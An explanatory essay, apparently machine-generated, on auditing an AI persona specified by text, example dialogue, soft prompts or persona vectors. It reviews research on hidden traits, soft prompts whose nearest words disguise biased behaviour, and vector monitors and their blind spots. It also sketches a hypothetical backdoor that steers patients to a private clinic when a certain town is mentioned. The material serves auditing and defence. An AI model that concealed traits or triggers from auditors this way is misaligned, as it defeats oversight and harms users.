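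Twelve models from four companies answered some 300,000 scenarios. In more than 220,000 of them, at least two models differed significantly in which value they favoured, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged substantially. But the companies don't all train on the same principles, so these figures are weak evidence of how models interpret a single text. The comparison of five OpenAI models, which share a spec, is more informative. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was one of the five, judged whether each answer complied with the spec. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

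| Scenarios | All five comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The selection explains part of the contrast, because five very different answers are unlikely to all comply with the spec. The models also differ in size and training, so they might behave differently even if they interpreted the spec the same way.

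The judges provide cleaner evidence, because each had the complete spec. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, but two judges flagging answers at random, at the rates of Claude and o3, would agree 51% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 found no falsehoods in the course and passed it, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it as inaccurate because it omitted two well-established theories. Both readings fit the wording on factual accuracy, but they differed on whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

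An auditor who reads the spec can also make a wrong prediction when the models all behave alike. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. An auditor who relied on the spec's passages about accuracy would have expected this refusal. But the spec also includes a principle that no topic is off limits, and an example in which the model writes a tobacco company's business plan without raising moral concerns. An auditor who relied on those passages would have expected the models to write the essay.

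Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to be difficult, so the judges would presumably agree more often about ordinary requests. Maureen's description is also much shorter than the spec, so it has fewer clauses that could conflict but leaves more cases uncovered. If two auditors disagree about how "You tell people the truth" applies to the man who would rather not know his scan result, the developer learns which sentence needs an addition.

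A specification written in words can hide little, because the auditor reads the same text the model receives. (An auditor should still list the tokens, since text can contain invisible characters.) But familiar words can affect a model in ways no reader would expect, as "maximally based" did in Grok's prompt.

### What readable examples can conceal

Example dialogue is just as legible, but the auditor has to infer the character from it, and the trait that matters may not show in any single line. The extreme case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A model instructed to love cats continues lists of numbers, and a second model retrained on those lists starts to prefer cats too, though an auditor could read all the lists without finding any mention of cats. Maureen's exemplars are in the context and don't change any weights, but Radmard's experiment with nonsense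 questions suggests that examples in context can also carry a hidden trait.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that makes such data most probable. As in soft-prompt training, the loss is lowest when the model's replies have the same distribution as the data, and the prompt that produced the data achieves this. Hu and colleagues extend Nikolaou and colleagues' result about activations to show that, almost surely, no other text prompt gives exactly the same output probabilities. With unlimited data, only the original prompt minimizes the loss. A finite dataset could hardly distinguish "You love cats" from "You adore cats", but either would be good enough for an auditor.

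Nobody can try every prompt, so the researchers' method, SALVE, trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the data, puts it where the system prompt would go, and asks the model to repeat its system prompt. SALVE samples the answer one sentence at a time, and after each sentence it keeps the four versions of the answer that best predict the data. The researchers ran it 20 times on number lists from models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls.

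| System prompt | Loss on new lists | Model prefers the animal | Prompt names the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.410 | 98% | |
| None | 0.523 | 4% | |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also questions the model | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| GBDA, a gradient search over tokens | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |

The last two rows have nearly the same loss, but GBDA's strings are gibberish and give the model hardly any fondness for the animal. A prompt can therefore fit the data fairly well without capturing the trait behind it.

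SALVE's target was easy to recover because the true prompt was four sentences about one overwhelming preference, which left traces throughout the data. A trait of Maureen's that appears in one reply out of a thousand would barely affect the loss, so the search could miss it. Hu and colleagues also used the method to recover traits from text written by steered models, though less reliably, so an auditor can use it to look for words that describe a persona vector.

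### The nearest words to a soft prompt

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to look up the vocabulary item closest to each vector. Lester and colleagues tried this and got words that were often related to the task but didn't form readable text.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the words nearest to a soft prompt can also mislead. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, and added a penalty to the usual loss for moving away from a chosen text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On average across the tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by about 94%, and accuracy fell by less than 2%. One soft prompt sorted news with 89% accuracy while its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another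 rated film reviews about as well as an unconstrained soft prompt, though its nearest words were a line of computer code.

This is possible because each token is the nearest one to a whole region of the space, and a vector can move anywhere in that region without changing its nearest token. Even within a small region, the optimiser can change the model's behaviour, because small differences between vectors can grow as they pass through the model's layers. The disguise reduced accuracy less in larger models, by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Disguising the prompt was hard with only four vectors but easy with fourteen or more.

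Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The company shows customers the nearest words, which describe a fair procedure, while the vectors cause the model to mark down applicants from a minority group. The researchers trained the mismatch in their experiment on purpose, so it doesn't show how often an honest soft prompt would mislead a reader. But accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average whether the nearest words were made to match a description of the true task or an irrelevant one. So if the words nearest to Maureen's soft prompt were "blunt kind nurse", this would be no evidence that she was any of those things.

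### Asking the model what a vector means

The model can use a soft prompt, so it may also be able to describe it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested this with a single vector in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's vector, using requests that ended "Give me a … answer", followed by answers of a particular kind. Then they asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, the model gave a definition that called such answers "a digital shrug" and mentioned truncated sentences and missing words.

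A fluent definition may still be made up, so the researchers tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the word, a method called plug-in evaluation. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the full definitions by summarising the model's replies to twelve questions. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples each version closed.

| Trained for | New word | Full definition | Best one-word synonym |
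|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

These are good results for a model that had no training in describing its own vectors. But a high score doesn't mean the definition is right. The definition for wrong answers is an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. It produces even more wrongness than the training examples, but of a different kind. An auditor who measured only wrongness would accept the definition.

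Some of the definitions presumably also describe where a vector started, not what it had learned. The vector for using "like" started as the embedding of "single", and the synonyms the model gave for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), found that a model asked about a word learned this way sometimes makes up more new words.

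The strangest synonym Gemma gave for a word that meant single-sentence answers was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's replies from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from a median of 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. It also poses a problem for auditing ordinary descriptions, because a legible English word affected two models in a way a human reader wouldn't guess.

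Other tools interpret the activations that a soft prompt produces. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) introduces InSPEcT, which runs the model on the soft prompt and copies activations from one layer into a second run, where the surrounding text prompts the model to describe them in words. For a soft prompt that separated opinions from facts, one description was "subjective opinion or objective fact?"

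InSPEcT's output depends heavily on which layer the activations come from and which layer they go to. Kongsomjit and colleagues counted 1,024 combinations in Llama 3.1 8B and found that most produced nonsense. An auditor would have to choose a combination by testing them on soft prompts whose content was already known. On a new set of classification tasks, InSPEcT recovered none of the category names, while the translator that Kongsomjit and colleagues trained for the purpose recovered 80%.

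For a soft prompt that sorted sentences about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, the translator listed all five instruments but also added harp, cello and banjo. It may have read only "musical instruments" from the vectors and guessed the rest. In an audit of Maureen, the translator could similarly report that she is gentle when the vectors only encode that she is a nurse, because text often describes nurses as gentle.

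An auditor can detect guessing by running the same procedure without the soft prompt. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes this control in a study of models that find objects in images. The text recovered with the soft prompt scored 12.5 as an instruction for the task, matching the best dedicated prompt search method. The same procedure without a soft prompt scored 12.2, so nearly all of the score came from the procedure.

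### Two vectors that act alike

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a model's behaviour can't justify the belief that a persona vector's direction is how the model represents a trait. The vector usually comes with a label, such as "blunt", which can lead an auditor to believe this about bluntness.

In the two-number example, the bluntness vector was (2, 0). Suppose the output depends only on the first number. With a coefficient of 1.5, adding (2, 0) changes the activation from (0.5, 2) to (3.5, 2), and adding (2, 5) changes it to (3.5, 9.5). The replies are the same because the first number is 3.5 in both cases. Adding (2, −5) also produces the same replies, although it points in nearly the opposite direction to (2, 5), with a cosine of −0.72 between them.

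For a real model, let the matrix J describe how a small change to the activation changes the scores of all the possible next tokens. Steering by α*v* changes them by about αJ*v*. If there is a direction *v*₀ that the output ignores, so that J*v*₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and *v* + *v*₀ steers exactly as *v* does. Any multiple of *v*₀ works as well, so infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour. The argument needs such directions to exist, and J varies with the prompt, so the same direction has to work for all prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't prove this for any real model, but argue that outputs respond to far fewer directions than an activation has.

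They then made vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They altered each vector in ten ways, each time adding a random direction at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the replies to 100 prompts for the trait, and the scores were compared using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average d was 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen; by convention, anything below 0.2 is negligible. In a second experiment, they extracted each trait's vector by two methods. The cosines between the two vectors for each trait ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but their effects on the trait differed by a d of at most about 0.25.

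### How much the experiments show

Two vectors that do nothing would also give similar results, so the comparison needs to show that steering had an effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot the classifier scores at several steering strengths but give no effect size for steering against no steering. A difference of 0.12 would be trivial if steering moved a trait by 2 on the same scale, but meaningless if it moved the trait by only 0.1.

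The two vectors for positive sentiment in Llama have a cosine of −0.54, which makes this doubt more serious. If both have the same length, the second equals −0.54 times the first plus 0.84 times a vector *u* at right angles to the first. If *u* has no effect on sentiment, the second vector should push sentiment the opposite way, about half as hard. Yet the two gave similar scores (d = 0.19). Either *u* strongly affects sentiment, or neither vector moved sentiment much.

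An appendix to the same paper measures how far the next-token scores move, without using a classifier. This time the added direction was as long as the steering vector. It moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. If these directions had no effect on the output, the figures would be close to zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding the direction changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the original vector with a random one. This is roughly what one would expect from the geometry. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to the original moves the activation by 1, while replacing the original with that vector moves it by √2 if both have length 1, which gives a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's five ratios all lie between 0.67 and 0.73, as one would expect if the model responded about equally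 to every direction.

The estimate of how many directions don't affect the output is also weak. It is based on counting the directions in which activations varied over 200 prompts. If each prompt supplied one activation, at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 directions could have shown any variation, even if the others also affect the output. Steering also produces activations that no prompt does, so a direction that ordinary text leaves unused may still affect the output.

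The proof treats the model as linear, which becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. The error grows with the square of the coefficient α, so doubling α roughly quadruples it. The classifier scores stayed similar up to a coefficient of 3, but the classifiers had also missed large changes in the next-token scores, so they may miss this error too. Most models also rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. In the example, this changes the first number from 3.5 to 0.87 in (3.5, 2) and to 0.35 in (3.5, 9.5). The second number therefore affects the output even though no layer uses it directly, because the larger it is, the more rescaling shrinks the first.

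In a test on different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers. But noise raises the standard deviation, which normally makes d smaller.

The narrower finding that remains is that a random addition can change a model's output considerably without changing its score for one trait. This is worse for an auditor than the original claim, because a direction that didn't affect the output would be harmless. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, −2) might score the same for bluntness while only the second makes Maureen cruel. But an auditor usually has the vector and wants to know what it does, so it doesn't matter that other vectors would do the same. The auditor only has to ignore the label and test the vector itself.

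### A number to monitor

Unlike a description, a vector gives an auditor a number at every token. For Maureen, this could be the projection of her activations onto a cruelty vector.

Two vectors that steer a model equally well may still differ as monitors. If the output depends only on the first of an activation's two numbers, adding (2, 0) or (2, 5) makes the reply equally blunt. The activation (0.5, 5) leads to a tactful reply. Its projection is 0.5 onto (2, 0) but 4.8 onto (2, 5), so an alarm set at 3 would wrongly flag the reply as blunt if it used the second vector. A vector that has passed a steering test therefore needs a separate test as a monitor.

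That test should include cruel replies at a realistic rate. Suppose 1% of Maureen's replies are cruel, and the alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off for 5% of the others. Then only about 15% of alarms are for cruel replies (0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495)). The alarm could still be useful for choosing which replies a person should read, but not for blocking replies.

If a monitor raises no alarm, that is only weak evidence that a trait is absent, because the monitor covers only the directions that somebody has extracted. Extraction failed on gpt-oss-20b when the model refused to write examples of evil behaviour. Zeng and colleagues then took a vector from a retrained copy, and it produced the trait in the original model, though that model still sometimes refused in its written reasoning. The failed extraction therefore did not mean that there was nothing for an auditor to find.

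### Auditing Maureen

An audit can start in the same way for every medium.

1. Two auditors study the specification separately and write down what Maureen will do in response to each of 100 messages. These include the infected hand, the brother-in-law's opinion, the unwanted scan result, roses and income tax.
2. A third person makes the same predictions knowing only which model she runs on.
3. The auditors sample 20 replies to each message from the exact model version that patients will use. Scorers who haven't seen the predictions record what she did.
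4. The auditors compare the results. If they were right about 80 messages and the third person about 70, the specification told them something about only ten.

The specification is ambiguous if two auditors read it and disagree about how the model will behave. If they make the same wrong prediction, the model has picked up something from the specification that they missed. The remaining checks depend on whether the specification is a description, example dialogue, a soft prompt or a persona vector.

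| Medium | How to read it | What to compare it with | How to look for hidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Read the text and list its tokens | A reworded version | Delete one sentence at a time and look for changes that its meaning doesn't explain |
| Example dialogue | Have each auditor describe the speaker, then search for the description that best predicts her lines | The same questions with an ordinary assistant's replies | Paraphrase every line and see whether any trait disappears |
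| Soft prompt | Ignore the nearest words, ask the model for a description, and put that in the soft prompt's place | The same procedure with no soft prompt, and with an unrelated one | Compare the soft prompt with its description on subjects outside the training data |
| Persona vectors | Read the trait descriptions and contrasting prompts that produced them | No steering, and random vectors of the same length | At the coefficients in use, score kindness, honesty and care with doses as well as bluntness |

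Sampling can put an upper limit on how common a fault is likely to be. If none of 300 randomly chosen patient messages gets careless advice, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such messages would. Sampling is much less useful for detecting a deliberate trick. Suppose someone has trained Maureen's soft prompt to recommend one private clinic whenever a patient mentions a certain town, and one message in 10,000 mentions it. A sample of 300 messages has only about a 3% chance of including a message that mentions the town.

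To detect tricks of this kind, the auditor needs to know how the developer made the specification. For a persona vector, the auditor can repeat the extraction from the developer's prompts and compare the result with the vector in use. The two should nearly match, and the developer would have to explain any large difference. This test is harder to apply to a soft prompt, because training from another random start gives different vectors even when the developer has been honest. The auditor would need the original data, starting values and settings to reproduce the soft prompt, and would then have to read the several hundred dialogues in the data for anything Maureen shouldn't have learned.
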